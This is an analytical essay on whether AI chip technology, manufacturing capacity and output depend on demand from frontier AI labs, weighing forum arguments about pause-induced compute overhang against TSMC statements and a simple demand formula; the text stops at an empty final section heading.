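# Does AI hardware progress depend on demand from frontier labs, and how could the claim be tested?

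## The dispute, the chip supply chain and the claim in exact terms

AI hardware is the computing equipment used to build and run artificial intelligence models. It consists chiefly of specialised chips, along with the memory, networks and power supplies that support them. The frontier labs, the few developers of the most capable general models, are among its heaviest users. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). For years these labs have scaled, meaning they have trained new models with far more computing than earlier ones. The dispute is over whether chips would stop getting better and more plentiful if the labs stopped scaling.

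The question arises from a dispute over pausing AI development. A pause means halting or capping the largest training runs, a much narrower policy than banning all AI research or the sale of AI services. Advocates hope a pause would allow more time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Whether it would add much time depends partly on what the chip industry does during the pause.

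### The overhang argument and the reply to it

If governments cap training runs for several years while chip companies carry on as before, each dollar will buy more computing every year and data centres will fill with the new chips. When the cap lifts, a lab can train a model with many times the computing of its last one, and may gain in months what it would otherwise have gained over years. The room for this sudden jump is called the overhang. Such a jump would give safety researchers less time with each level of capability than if nobody had paused.

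In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman says an overhang does harm only if two conditions hold. First, the cap must end suddenly or labs must find a way around it. Second, labs must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without the cap. He compares two simple models. In one, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and labs jump back up to it afterwards. In the other, labs resume at their old rate, so a two-year pause permanently sets capabilities back by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies between the two but does not claim to know where.

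People often treat the catch-up model's premise about hardware as too obvious to defend. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog wrote that computing "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI".

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, denies this in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which he wrote in August 2023 and published later. He argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances AI capabilities. He expects less investment in improving hardware and in the means of producing it, lower production, less spending on research and infrastructure, and fewer people entering the field. All of these are bottlenecks, and many involve sequential steps, so labs could not make up the lost years just by spending more after the pause.

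The demand model is the part of RobertM's case that concerns chips. It is the claim that chip research, manufacturing capacity and chip output respond substantially to demand from frontier labs. His case doesn't rest on this claim alone. He grants that a sharp spike after a pause would surprise him much less if the pause held back only one input while everything else continued at full speed. Someone could therefore reject the demand model and still doubt the overhang, by arguing that labs would be short of experience and know-how when they restarted.

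A critic in the comments replied with a scenario in which three more generations of chips arrive during a three-year pause, and by the end a dollar buys 64 times as much computing. RobertM asked whether the critic thought that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, plans without considering how many chips it expects to sell. RobertM said critics should either argue directly that the demand model was wrong or explain how their scenario was compatible with it.

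The challenge is fair, because forecasts of hardware growth usually extend a trend from a period when the labs were buying. The answer also matters for policy. If hardware growth depends on the labs' demand, a cap on training also slows the growth of the computing stock, which reduces the overhang created by the pause. If hardware would keep advancing at close to its old pace without that demand, a government worried about the jump would have to lift the cap gradually or restrict chips themselves. Another commenter on RobertM's post preferred restricting chips, reasoning that a five-year delay in opening a large chip factory is hard to make up.

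### From the lab to the toolmaker

Frontier labs mostly get chips from manufacturers through several kinds of intermediary companies, each of which has other customers.

Labs sell the public subscriptions to their models and charge businesses and software developers by usage. They need computing power for training, which makes a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own large data centres, and SpaceXAI has built its own.

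Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent computing to AI labs, as well as to banks, retailers, universities and governments, either by the hour or under multi-year contracts. Their capital expenditure, or capex, covers the buildings and servers. The most expensive part of an AI server is usually its accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads.

Nvidia designs accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs), which it first developed for video games. It sells them to cloud companies, server makers and, in some cases, directly to labs. AMD sells a competing line. Google and Amazon are cloud companies that also design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium respectively. Google also owns a frontier lab.

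Nvidia and AMD own no factories that could make these chips. They hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For leading accelerators, the foundry has mostly been TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC sells processed wafers, silicon discs that each carry many chips. Its generations of manufacturing methods, such as N3 and N2, are called process nodes. Customers for an advanced node include Apple and other makers of phone and computer processors.

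A processor of this kind needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built from stacks of memory chips, and sell it to the accelerator designers. They also supply ordinary memory for phones, laptops and servers. Advanced packaging then joins the HBM to the processor, and TSMC does much of that work too. A shortage of memory or packaging can limit accelerator production even when the foundry has wafers to spare.

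The toolmakers, at the far end of the supply chain, sell to foundries, memory makers and firms such as Intel that manufacture their own designs. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, and is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet type that the most advanced nodes require. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell machines that deposit and etch away thin layers of material.

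A lab's decision to stop scaling would have to pass through this whole chain, starting with the cloud company, which already owns the chips and can rent them to another customer. The cloud company orders fewer accelerators from Nvidia only if other customers are scarce, and Nvidia books fewer wafers only after those orders fall. Long contracts delay the effect at each step, and demand from other customers weakens it. ASML's orders, for example, also depend on demand for phones, cars and laptops. A lab might therefore account for a large part of a cloud company's AI business but a small part of a toolmaker's business.

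### Technology, capacity and output

People in the forum argument switched between three meanings of "hardware progress": technology, capacity and output. Technology means chips that deliver more speed per dollar (price-performance) or per watt. Capacity means the existing factories and tools for making chips. Output is the number of chips those factories make in a year.

Output can change soonest. A chip designer that loses orders can book fewer wafers, and because a wafer spends some months in production, the effect may show within a year. When demand rises, output soon reaches a limit because a full factory cannot make more chips.

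Capacity changes more slowly and rarely falls, because a finished factory remains when customers leave. Companies take years to plan, build and equip a factory, so those that open in the first years of a pause would already have been paid for before it began. A fall in demand can stop expansion, however, and the effect on expansion may be proportionally larger than the fall itself. For example, a foundry with 100 production lines might plan to add 20 next year. If it then expects demand to grow by 10 per cent instead of 20, it adds only 10 lines. Its capacity ends up about 8 per cent lower than planned (110 lines instead of 120), but its orders to toolmakers for new lines fall by half.

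A pause would probably take longest to affect chip technology. The chips that go on sale in its first year or two would come from research that began well before it, and engineers would not forget what they had learned. Research budgets do come largely from sales, but different improvements depend on different customers. Buyers of phones and laptops help to pay for a new process node, whereas work on HBM and accelerator design relies much more on AI customers. One part of chip technology could therefore slow while another kept its pace.

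The overhang depends on the mix of technological progress and production capacity. If technology kept improving while capacity stalled, a lab coming out of a pause would have excellent chips available, but not enough of them. It would have many chips of an older design if factories kept producing while technology stalled. The stock of computing also keeps growing when yearly output is flat, as long as new chips arrive faster than old ones retire.

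### The claim as a quantity

People on both sides argued mostly without numbers. yams, another LessWrong writer, at first dismissed the overhang argument as almost indefensible in a world where AI had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture". In a later reply to RobertM, yams, in *yams's shortform*, allowed that the matter takes "some calculation on the margin" and a concrete proposal for a pause to calculate with. A first approximation needs four quantities:

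proportional fall in the outcome ≈ s × c × (1 − r) × e

The outcome is one of the three parts of hardware progress, measured at a stated time after the pause begins.

- s is the labs' share of new chip purchases, including chips that cloud companies buy in order to rent to them.
- c is the part of the labs' demand that the pause cuts. A cap on the largest training runs leaves it well below one if the labs go on serving customers with the models they have.
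- r is the part of the lost demand that other buyers replace.
- e is the elasticity of the outcome: the percentage by which it changes, over the stated period, for each one per cent change in total demand.

The first three terms give the net fall in demand, and the elasticity converts that into a fall in chips made, factories built or speed per dollar. If the labs leave and Nvidia cuts its prices, new customers will appear, and they could be counted twice. To avoid this, r should include only what others would buy at the old price, and e should include the effect of cheaper chips.

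The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic, since the labs' real share of purchases is harder to determine. Suppose the labs buy 40 of every 100 new accelerators, a pause halves their demand, and other buyers replace a quarter of the loss. Total demand then falls by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15 per cent. If the elasticity of output over three years is 0.6, output in the third year is 9 per cent lower.

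The 9 per cent fall is relative to what output would have been without the pause. If output had been on course to double from 100 to 200, it would instead reach 182. It would still grow by 82 per cent during the pause, and there could still be a substantial overhang at the end.

The formula is an approximation for small changes. With a constant elasticity e, a net fall in demand of D lowers the outcome by exactly 1 − (1 − D)^e. For the 15 per cent fall above, this gives 9.3 per cent, close to the formula's 9 per cent. For an 80 per cent fall, it gives 62 per cent and the formula gives only 48, so the formula understates the effect of very large falls in demand.

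Unmet demand is a more serious problem for proportionality. Suppose that factories are full and buyers other than the labs have unfilled orders for another 25 accelerators. If the labs cancel 20 of their 40 orders, the waiting buyers take all 20 and output does not change. If the labs cancel all 40, the waiting buyers take 25 and the factories lose orders for 15. Doubling the cut raises the loss from zero to 15, so the response is no longer proportional, and r equals one until the queue runs out and then falls. Only other buyers' unfilled orders can offset the cuts, because the labs' own would disappear along with their plans to scale. A queue also protects this year's output better than it protects capacity, because a foundry deciding whether to build looks at the orders it expects years from now.

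### Strong and moderate versions

In response to RobertM's challenge, the critic called it completely implausible that "all demand for hardware is driven by a handful of labs" training the newest models. He said that gamers had paid for GPUs before the labs existed, and that demand for inference would keep rising during a pause.

This is a good reply to the strong claim that the labs drive nearly everything. In the formula, that claim is true only if s and e are near one and r is near zero at the same time, so that hardware falls almost one for one with the labs' cut. Even if s, 1 − r and e are each 0.8, which is generous, the fall is only about half the size of the cut.

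But RobertM had written only that the relevant inputs would see less demand at the margin. This is a moderate claim, not the strong one: other buyers matter, but hardware would still advance measurably more slowly without the labs. Pointing to gamers does not refute that. RobertM's own question also targeted a view that hardly anyone holds, that Nvidia ignores expected sales altogether. In a later comment, collected in *All of RobertM's Comments + Replies*, he said that events had borne out his argument, citing "obvious effects on chip production" and attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants for nearby data centres. He did not say how large the effects were, or how much of them came from the labs.

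A third participant in the comments on RobertM's post took a position between the two. He thought that the supply chain and scarce expertise limit hardware progress more than demand does, but that demand's role is not insignificant. He guessed that about 90 per cent of the overhang problem would remain if a pause stopped only the training of the largest models. That figure covers better algorithms as well as better chips, and he showed no calculation for it.

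Few people would deny that losing large customers has some effect on an industry, but the moderate claim, that demand from frontier labs "matters at the margin", is close to useless without a number. It would be true if the effect were 2 per cent, which would leave the overhang argument almost unchanged, and also if it were 50 per cent, which would remove much of the argument's hardware premise.

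## The case that hardware follows the labs' demand

The demand model starts from an ordinary fact about manufacturing, which is that companies build what they expect to sell. RobertM never set the model out formally, but his remarks and those of others who think as he does about chips add up to an argument:

- Chip companies set their research budgets, factory plans and production by the sales they expect.
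- Frontier labs, and the cloud companies that buy chips to serve them, account for a large and growing part of those expected sales.
- Other buyers would not replace all of that demand at the same prices.
- So if the labs cut back, and the industry believes the cut will last, research, capacity and output will all end up lower than they would have been.

RobertM doesn't state the point about other buyers, though the conclusion fails without it.

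### From a compute contract to a tool order

Suppose a lab decides to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. It signs a multi-year contract with a cloud company, which counts on the income and spends more on land, power, buildings and servers. The cloud company orders accelerators for the servers from Nvidia, which reserves wafers, packaging and memory. TSMC compares these requests with its capacity, decides whether to build more, and orders lithography and etching machines years before it needs them. If the lab drops its plan, it never signs the contract, and each of these companies has slightly less reason to expand.

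Frontier labs' demand used to matter less to hardware progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that developers of frontier models once needed to rent only small amounts of computing. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of GPUs, and to go further they need new data centres and more chip factories. Epoch AI also suggests that companies could raise their investment about tenfold at a time and decide at each stage whether to continue. If so, each stage depends on a new decision by the labs and their backers, and a pause would make that decision for all of them at once.

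### How TSMC decides what to build

Information can travel along this long supply chain faster than orders do. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company plans capacity with its customers and with its customers' customers, who are mainly cloud companies. TSMC can therefore learn that a cloud company has changed its plans before Nvidia changes an order.

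Wei discounts what customers tell him. He said he believed each one was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. TSMC makes its own estimate of the market, and it checks the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres so that its chips do not end up in inventory. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives a Chinese transcript of the October call, in which Wei said TSMC's own teams had checked construction and power supply at American data centres and found the cloud companies well prepared.

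These checks are relevant to the fear that chips will pile up during a pause. If cloud companies stopped building, TSMC would probably find out within months, and it has said that it does not want to make chips that will sit in a warehouse. But the checks would not keep chips out of data centres that had found other tenants.

TSMC also bases its factory plans on the demand it forecasts. When an analyst asked for a timetable for new investment in Arizona, Wei answered that it would depend mostly on the market and customers' demand. The company normally stops adding capacity to a process node once it has reached its target, but it is making an exception for N3. In October it added another factory in Tainan to the three extra ones it had already planned, because it expects demand for that node to stay strong for years. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex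 unchanged* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Wendell Huang, gave the same reason for the company's high capex and expected spending to keep rising with customer demand.

This is good evidence that a leading chip manufacturer invests according to the sales it expects, but a company on an earnings call wants shareholders to think it is disciplined. Wei also mentioned motives other than expected sales. He takes competitors into account, and in October he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. Part of the increase in the 2026 budget comes from higher tool prices. All of these statements were also made during a boom, and a company that adds factories when its forecast rises may be slower to cancel them when the forecast falls.

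TSMC's account gives less support to the claim about the labs' share. Asked what was behind the higher capex, Wei said, "It's all AI related, everything." High-performance computing brought in 68 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, against 21 per cent for smartphones, but that category is broader than AI, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out. The cloud companies are also not the same as the labs. TSMC may hear fairly directly what the labs inside Google and Meta need, but it sees OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans combined with everything else their cloud providers expect to rent out.

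Some market analysts assume that hardware depends on the labs' demand. Zavier Wong of the brokerage eToro said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, and he gave slower development of new models by AI labs as one possible cause of a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). His remark is close to the demand model, but he was speaking to investors and may have been thinking of profits and share prices. He didn't estimate how much chip production would fall.

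### Chip sales as research money

The version of the argument about technology needs a weaker assumption, that AI spending merely stops growing. It came up in the discussion of Vladimir_Nesov's LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, which argued that funding cannot sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then.

Two people in the discussion settled on a rough projection for 2028 to 2045 in which investment in computing grows by a factor of 1.1 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.4. Available computing would then grow by a factor of about 1.55 a year, compared with about 3.5 recently. In this projection, investment almost stops growing while chips keep improving at their historical pace.

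Another commenter questioned this, reasoning that keeping up the rate of improvement takes exponentially growing research budgets and researcher hours. If total spending on chips levels off, the commenter argued, the research budgets of Nvidia and others will too, and efficiency gains will fall to nearly zero. If spending grows 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, available computing grows about 75-fold in ten years. If price-performance grows only 1.2-fold a year, available computing grows about 16-fold.

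A third participant replied that computing speed per unit of chip area had grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year, with denser transistors contributing a factor of about 1.25 and Nvidia's chip design about 1.1. On those figures, density accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the compounded gain, and it depends more on foundries and toolmakers than on Nvidia. The sceptical commenter answered that the density trend also depends on fast-growing research spending, and that most future growth in that spending would come through AI chips. But the commenter conceded that phones and other products might bring in enough money to keep transistor research growing.

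This concession matters because TSMC's next nodes have other customers. Wei reported strong interest in A14, the node after N2, from both smartphone and AI chip makers. If the labs stopped scaling, density research would lose only one of several sources of funding.

"Nearly zero" also overstates how much a flat budget would slow progress at first. Suppose each doubling of chip efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. If the budget doubles every two years, efficiency does too, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If the budget then stays flat, the next doubling takes four years and the one after that takes eight. The yearly factor drops to about 1.2 and then to about 1.1, so progress slows a lot but doesn't stop. These numbers are only an illustration, and the slowdown would be milder if each doubling took less than twice the research of the one before.

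The effect would also take years to appear. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a node like A14, build the capacity and reach volume production. It has scheduled volume production of A14 for 2028 and of two successors for 2029. A three-year pause starting in late 2026 would end before the research it prevented could have produced many chips.

Some evidence suggests that research spending follows sales. TSMC's revenue in Taiwan dollars rose by 12 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 17.6 per cent in the third. Its operating expenses, which include research, fell from 8.3 per cent of revenue in the first quarter to 7.8 per cent in the second and third. Over the two quarters, revenue grew by about 32 per cent and operating expenses by about 24 per cent. This roughly fits the argument, but operating expenses also cover administration and selling, and half a year is a short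 period for judging a research programme.

### What more factories do for everyone else

A 2024 debate about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, led to a different argument for the same conclusion. Altman wanted to raise money for chip manufacturing, and participants in the debate put the sum at $7 trillion. One participant thought the plan might make AI development smoother, because the new factories would produce accelerators specialised for existing kinds of model, and those chips would be of little use to a radically different and more dangerous design.

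An opponent replied that factories built for AI chips would also make other chips cheaper and more plentiful, in three ways. Investors who had spent so much on a factory would have it make whatever earned the most. Even if it made only specialised chips, older factories would lose that business and switch to general-purpose chips. In the longer term, toolmakers with more factories to supply could spread their costs over more machines and invest more in improving the manufacturing process, which would lower costs across the industry.

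Under the demand model, the labs' effect on toolmakers also influences the price of chips that other customers buy. If the labs paused, toolmakers would sell fewer machines, face higher costs per machine and have less to spend on research, so phone makers and universities would eventually pay more for their chips than they otherwise would have. The size of the effect depends on how much of the toolmakers' business comes from the labs, and nobody in the debate gave a figure for that.

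The opponent's other two points are a problem for the demand model. First, if factories can switch between products, a factory that loses its AI orders can make something else. TSMC already shares capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 nodes and converts N5 tools to make N3 wafers. Second, if a pause made components cheaper, some buyers might return. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets.

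A defender of the demand model can accept this for existing factories. A phone maker that returns because chips have become cheaper keeps a production line busy but gives TSMC little reason to build another. So in the second year of a pause, factories could be full even as orders for new tools fell steeply.

### Three months and ten years

Because the model is about anticipated demand, the effect of a pause depends on how long it is expected to last, which current orders don't show. Suppose a factory takes three years to build and must then earn back its cost over five. A planner can ignore a three-month halt, which will end long before the factory opens. A ten-year halt would cover all five years in which the factory has to earn back its cost.

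The pause's credibility matters just as much. Suppose the labs' cut would remove 30 per cent of the factory's sales while a pause was in force. Expected sales fall by the full 30 per cent if the planner is certain that the pause will last through those five years, but by only 6 per cent if the planner gives it a one-in-five chance of lasting, in which case the company may well build anyway. A ten-year pause could hardly affect investment if the industry expected the next government to repeal it. A three-month halt could reduce investment more than its length suggests if companies expected many more to follow.

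If chip companies expect the cap to lift on a known date and the labs to rush to buy when it does, they have a reason to keep building through the pause. A fixed end date would then preserve much of the hardware growth that a pause would prevent under the demand model. An uncertain end date would probably deter more building, because companies can postpone the decision to build a factory but cannot easily undo it once the factory is finished.

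Calls for a slowdown may change little on their own. TSMC heard the calls made in September and October 2026 for American labs to slow down, and still reaffirmed its spending plans in October. It might have thought a slowdown was unlikely, or that one would not hurt its sales much. Only the second explanation would count against the demand model, and nothing Wei said that month shows which is correct.

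For the same reason, a rise in chip shipments six months into a pause would not refute the model, since those chips would have been planned before the pause. A change in what companies plan to build three or five years ahead would be a better early sign.

### From a training cap to a lower forecast

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that a cap on training would substantially lower the chip industry's sales forecasts. It is hard to dispute that chip companies, or at least TSMC, invest according to expected sales. But TSMC's expected sales depend increasingly on people using AI. In July TSMC raised its capex plan and cited the new market for agentic AI, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, which it said had revived demand for ordinary data-centre processors. In October Wei also cited the spread of open-source models, which anyone can run, and said he expected it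 to increase demand for advanced chips. These agentic systems and open-source models would remain in use under a cap on the largest training runs.

A commenter on RobertM's post had similarly objected that existing commitments would delay any cut in hardware research by a few years, and that there might be no meaningful cut if companies deployed existing models everywhere. Robotics, for example, could need a great deal of hardware without any further advance in AI.

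RobertM had asked another critic, who imagined three new generations of chips arriving during a pause, whether the labs would really keep raising their spending along a smooth exponential for the whole pause, and what would happen if it lasted ten years. The argument behind his question is that a fixed set of models can do only so many jobs, so their use must level off eventually. Customers who expect nothing better next year have less reason to reserve more computing, and investors have less reason to pay for it. Slower growth is enough to harm research budgets and new factories, even if total use never falls.

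This argument is stronger for a ten-year pause than for a three-year one. Businesses may take years to adopt the models that already exist, and during that time demand for inference could keep rising fast enough to justify the factories under construction. How soon demand would level off depends on how much of the recent growth in use came from better models and how much from more people adopting existing ones. RobertM and his critics each assumed an answer without offering a measurement.

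## The case that hardware would keep improving without the labs

A critic of the demand model can accept that chip companies build what they expect to sell but argue that a pause would barely slow them, because someone else would buy the chips. Another critic might say that sales matter little, and that chips improve about as fast as engineers can improve them, whoever pays. People in the forum debate moved between these positions, sometimes within one comment, but the two call for different evidence. For example, evidence that phone buyers pay for most of the research behind a new process node would support the first position and weaken the second.

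### Chips that gamers paid for

Nvidia built its business selling graphics cards to people who played video games. In 2001 it released the GeForce 3, whose circuits game developers could program themselves instead of choosing from fixed effects. In 2006 it announced CUDA, a system for running general calculations on its graphics chips. In 2012, before OpenAI existed, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and many researchers then took up neural networks and GPUs together.

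The critic who brought up gaming in the comments on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* was right about the past. That history also shows that a consumer market can pay for years of progress in the kind of chip AI needs without anyone intending it.

But who paid in 2012 is weak evidence of who pays now. In 2017 Nvidia released a data-centre chip with tensor cores, circuits that do the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks, and it added them to gaming cards the following year. By then some of the improvements in gaming cards came from work done for AI customers, though few of those customers were frontier labs.

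Gamers may since have become a lower priority for Nvidia. Sims reports in *Nvidia RTX 60 GPUs might not arrive until 2027* that Nvidia showed no new GeForce cards at the CES trade show, and some observers guessed that AI demand had left too little memory for them. A well-known leaker expects the next generation in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, about two and a half years after the last one. This is rumour and speculation, but if it is correct, gamers no longer determine when Nvidia releases new chips, and a pause might free the memory they are waiting for.

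### Who else would buy the chips

The argument that other buyers would sustain demand answers RobertM most directly, because it accepts his account of how chip companies plan. The possible buyers include businesses running existing models, websites whose recommender systems choose posts and adverts, robot makers, phone makers, and AI developers too small for the cap to affect. One commenter thought a pause would give some of these smaller developers an extra reason to invest, because the leaders could no longer pull away. A new company could catch up and be ready to race when the cap lifted, or pursue methods that the cap didn't cover.

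Use of existing models may also keep growing for years. Tom Reed, summarising a podcast interview, reports the guest's view that current models are so far from full adoption that there is a "product overhang". Society could spend years learning to use them better even if all new training stopped.

Some proposals for a pause would keep the labs buying chips. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would make companies use all their computing for inference for outside customers for a time. A longer-lasting option would reserve minimum shares of computing, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. One purpose of the inference minimum is to let the companies keep earning revenue. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that if automated AI research becomes too risky, the government should encourage companies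 to move computing and staff into inference, new applications or safety work. This kind of policy makes c small in the formula for the size of the effect, because the labs' demand for chips falls by much less than their training does.

A supporter of the demand model can reply that a lab can keep its chips busy without ordering new ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that uses 50 per cent of its computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. These shares are assumed, not measured, so they support only a rough calculation. If a pause made that lab give all its computing to customers, it could serve 2.2 times as much demand without buying any chips. If customer demand grew by 50 per cent a year, the lab would need no new chips for about two years. If demand doubled every year, it would need them after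 about 14 months, or sooner if customers were already waiting. A cap on training could therefore reduce a lab's orders at first even while its business grew.

A cap might free money as well as chips, since a lab that can't spend money on a larger training run could spend more on serving customers. This is plausible for money the lab earns, but less so for money from investors, many of whom are paying for the prospect of better models. Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts lists several ways AI progress leads to more AI progress, including that better models bring in revenue and that the promise of greater capabilities attracts investment. A pause would weaken both. Stein-Perlman also doubts that labs would turn to products if they couldn't do bigger training runs, because he guesses that they don't trade one off against the other much.

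The replacement buyers would also have to make up for the labs' planned growth, which is much harder than replacing their current purchases. In an invented example, the labs buy 40 accelerators this year and plan to buy 50 per cent more each year, while everyone else buys 60 and plans to buy 10 per cent more. Total annual purchases would reach about 215 in three years, but only 120 if a pause held the labs at 40. To restore the total to 215, the other buyers would have to buy 175, almost three times what they buy now, which means increasing their purchases by 43 per cent a year instead of 10.

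Other buyers may also want different parts. Phones and gaming cards use advanced processors but not HBM. If phone makers and gamers took up all the wafers that the labs gave up, the foundry would lose little business, but the factories that make HBM and do advanced packaging would lose the labs' orders. Companies running existing models are better substitutes because they need the same accelerators as the labs. So r differs across the supply chain, and showing that TSMC would stay busy isn't enough to show that accelerators would keep improving.

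### The trend as a guide

Critics who expect hardware to keep improving along its long-run trend do not need to identify who would replace the labs as buyers. Military and space programmes were leading customers for early integrated circuits, followed by makers of large computers, then PCs, then phones, and computing kept getting cheaper throughout. It continued to do so after PC sales peaked around 2011, when someone who attributed the trend to those sales would have expected it to falter. The long trend may therefore be a better guide to future progress than any account of who is paying for it.

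Vladimir_Nesov's post *Slowdown After 2028* relies on the long-run trend in price-performance. It projects that once funding stops rising, training systems will grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. The post checks this rate against two generations of Nvidia systems. A large data centre of H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, including everything around the chips. Its successor cost about $55,000 per chip, but each chip was 2.5 times as fast. If the two generations are counted as two years apart, price-performance rose 1.42-fold a year, compared with a long-run estimate of 1.39.

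In this comparison, price-performance had barely moved off its old path even though AI spending had soared, as we would expect if existing momentum were driving hardware progress. But research takes years to reach the market, and Nvidia could charge high prices while chips were scarce, so any benefit of the boom might not have shown up yet. The comparison also can't show what would have happened without the labs, because both systems were built for a market in which the labs were buying.

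When challenged on whether the price-performance trend would last, Vladimir_Nesov defended it as a concrete starting point that forecasters can use and adjust without being confident in it. Vladimir_Nesov argued that price-performance had kept improving even though the number of transistors on a chip had mostly stopped growing at its old pace. At any given time, people had found it hard to predict what would sustain the trend, and then something did. The latest source of gains might be advanced packaging. Vladimir_Nesov was also wary of adjusting the forecast for "one-time" factors, because the whole trend may consist of such factors and different people notice different ones.

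I find no fault with this as advice for forecasting an undisturbed industry, but a pause is a disturbance.

One commenter objected that the hardware trend had rested on ever larger research budgets. When the leading customer changed in the past, the new one usually brought a larger market and the old ones kept buying. A pause would hold back the leading customer, and there might not be a larger one to take its place. The historical record contains few long periods in which total demand fell well short of what the industry had planned for, so it gives little guidance about what would happen in one.

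Momentum in hardware progress can also be a delayed effect of earlier demand. Vladimir_Nesov noted that the efficiency gains from spending from 2022 to 2030 have yet to appear and might keep the trend going in the 2030s, though it wasn't obvious that such an effect had mattered much recently. If it does matter, chips would keep improving for years into a pause because of what the labs bought beforehand.

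Price-performance is also an imperfect guide to technical progress because it includes the seller's profit. Estimates in the discussion of how much of a data centre's cost is avoidable chip margin ranged from about 25 per cent to at most 60 per cent. If competition removed all of that margin, a dollar would buy between 1.3 and 2.5 times as much computing with no technical progress. The higher figure equals almost three years of the trend of 1.4-fold growth a year, so price-performance could stay near its old path for most of a three-year pause while the technology stood still. A lab restarting after the pause would still benefit from the lower prices, but the gain would be a one-time one.

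Even if the trend holds exactly, three years of it gives 2.7 times as much computing per dollar, far less than the 64-fold gain that RobertM's critic imagined. Projections of rapid growth through a pause hold only if the labs or someone else keeps spending more. In Gan's model, for example, a lab's computing doubles every six months even while the lab holds back development. That rate is based on the history of training runs. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.4 in that fourfold yearly growth, and most of the rest came from developers spending more.

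The model depends heavily on the assumption that computing grows independently of everything else in it. Gan lists this assumption among the model's limitations. After waiting a year, the lab has four times the computing, so it can repeat its original development path using an eighth of its computing instead of half, and spend the rest on safety and customers. It would need a quarter if its computing had only doubled during the wait, and still half if it had not grown at all.

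### Scarce engineers and slow suppliers

The commenter who thought demand was the smaller factor expected hardware to keep its pace for a different reason. In their view, a limited supply chain and limited expertise already hold it back. If only so many people can design a better lithography machine, doubling the budget won't double the rate of improvement, and losing some of the budget may not slow it much either. Construction also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, and gives a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a very large data centre that Meta is building.

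A limit of this kind, like a queue of unfilled orders, protects progress from a small cut in demand better than from a large one. Companies also train engineers and suppliers add workshops because they expect to sell more, so a supply of expertise that looks fixed over two years may depend heavily on demand over ten. There is a separate dispute about whether recent shortages reflect physical limits or cautious manufacturers, and the commenter offered no measurement of either.

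Sam Altman's conduct suggests that at least one lab leader thinks money can move these limits. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accuses him of using the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushing to build far more computing hardware himself. The alleged hypocrisy is irrelevant here, but his attempt to add hardware is weak evidence that labs affect the supply, since it would make less sense if supply grew at the same rate whatever they did. He may, however, have mainly wanted a larger share of the chips for OpenAI.

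### What each argument would have to show

The critics' arguments bear on different terms of the formula, and only some of them deny that chip companies follow expected sales.

| Argument | Do chip companies follow expected sales? | What it implies if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gamers paid for early GPUs | Yes | The labs' share (s) was once negligible |
| Labs would switch to inference | Yes | The cut in their demand (c) is small |
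| Other buyers would step in | Yes | Replacement (r) is close to one |
| The long trend would continue | Hardly, at least for technology | The elasticity (e) is close to zero |
| Expertise and supply are the main limits | Partly | The elasticity (e) is low, at least for a few years |

The history of gaming and the existence of other buyers refute only the strong claim. To refute the moderate claim, a critic would have to show that c or e is close to zero, or that r is close to one, for the part of hardware progress in question. None of the commenters tried to estimate c, e or r.

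Some worries about a pause apply even if hardware progress depends on demand from frontier labs. The philosopher Toby Ord includes "letting compute accumulate" among the ways a moratorium could backfire, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Existing factories could keep adding to the stock of compute even if chip technology slowed and nobody built new factories.

The moderate claim can also be true without lending much support to RobertM's argument. In the earlier example, the labs buy 40 per cent of accelerators and a pause halves their demand. If other buyers replace half of that loss and the elasticity is only 0.3, output is only 3 per cent lower. The labs' demand would matter at the margin, as RobertM claims, but hardware would still advance at close to its old pace, as his critics claim.

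## How much of the demand for AI chips comes from frontier labs

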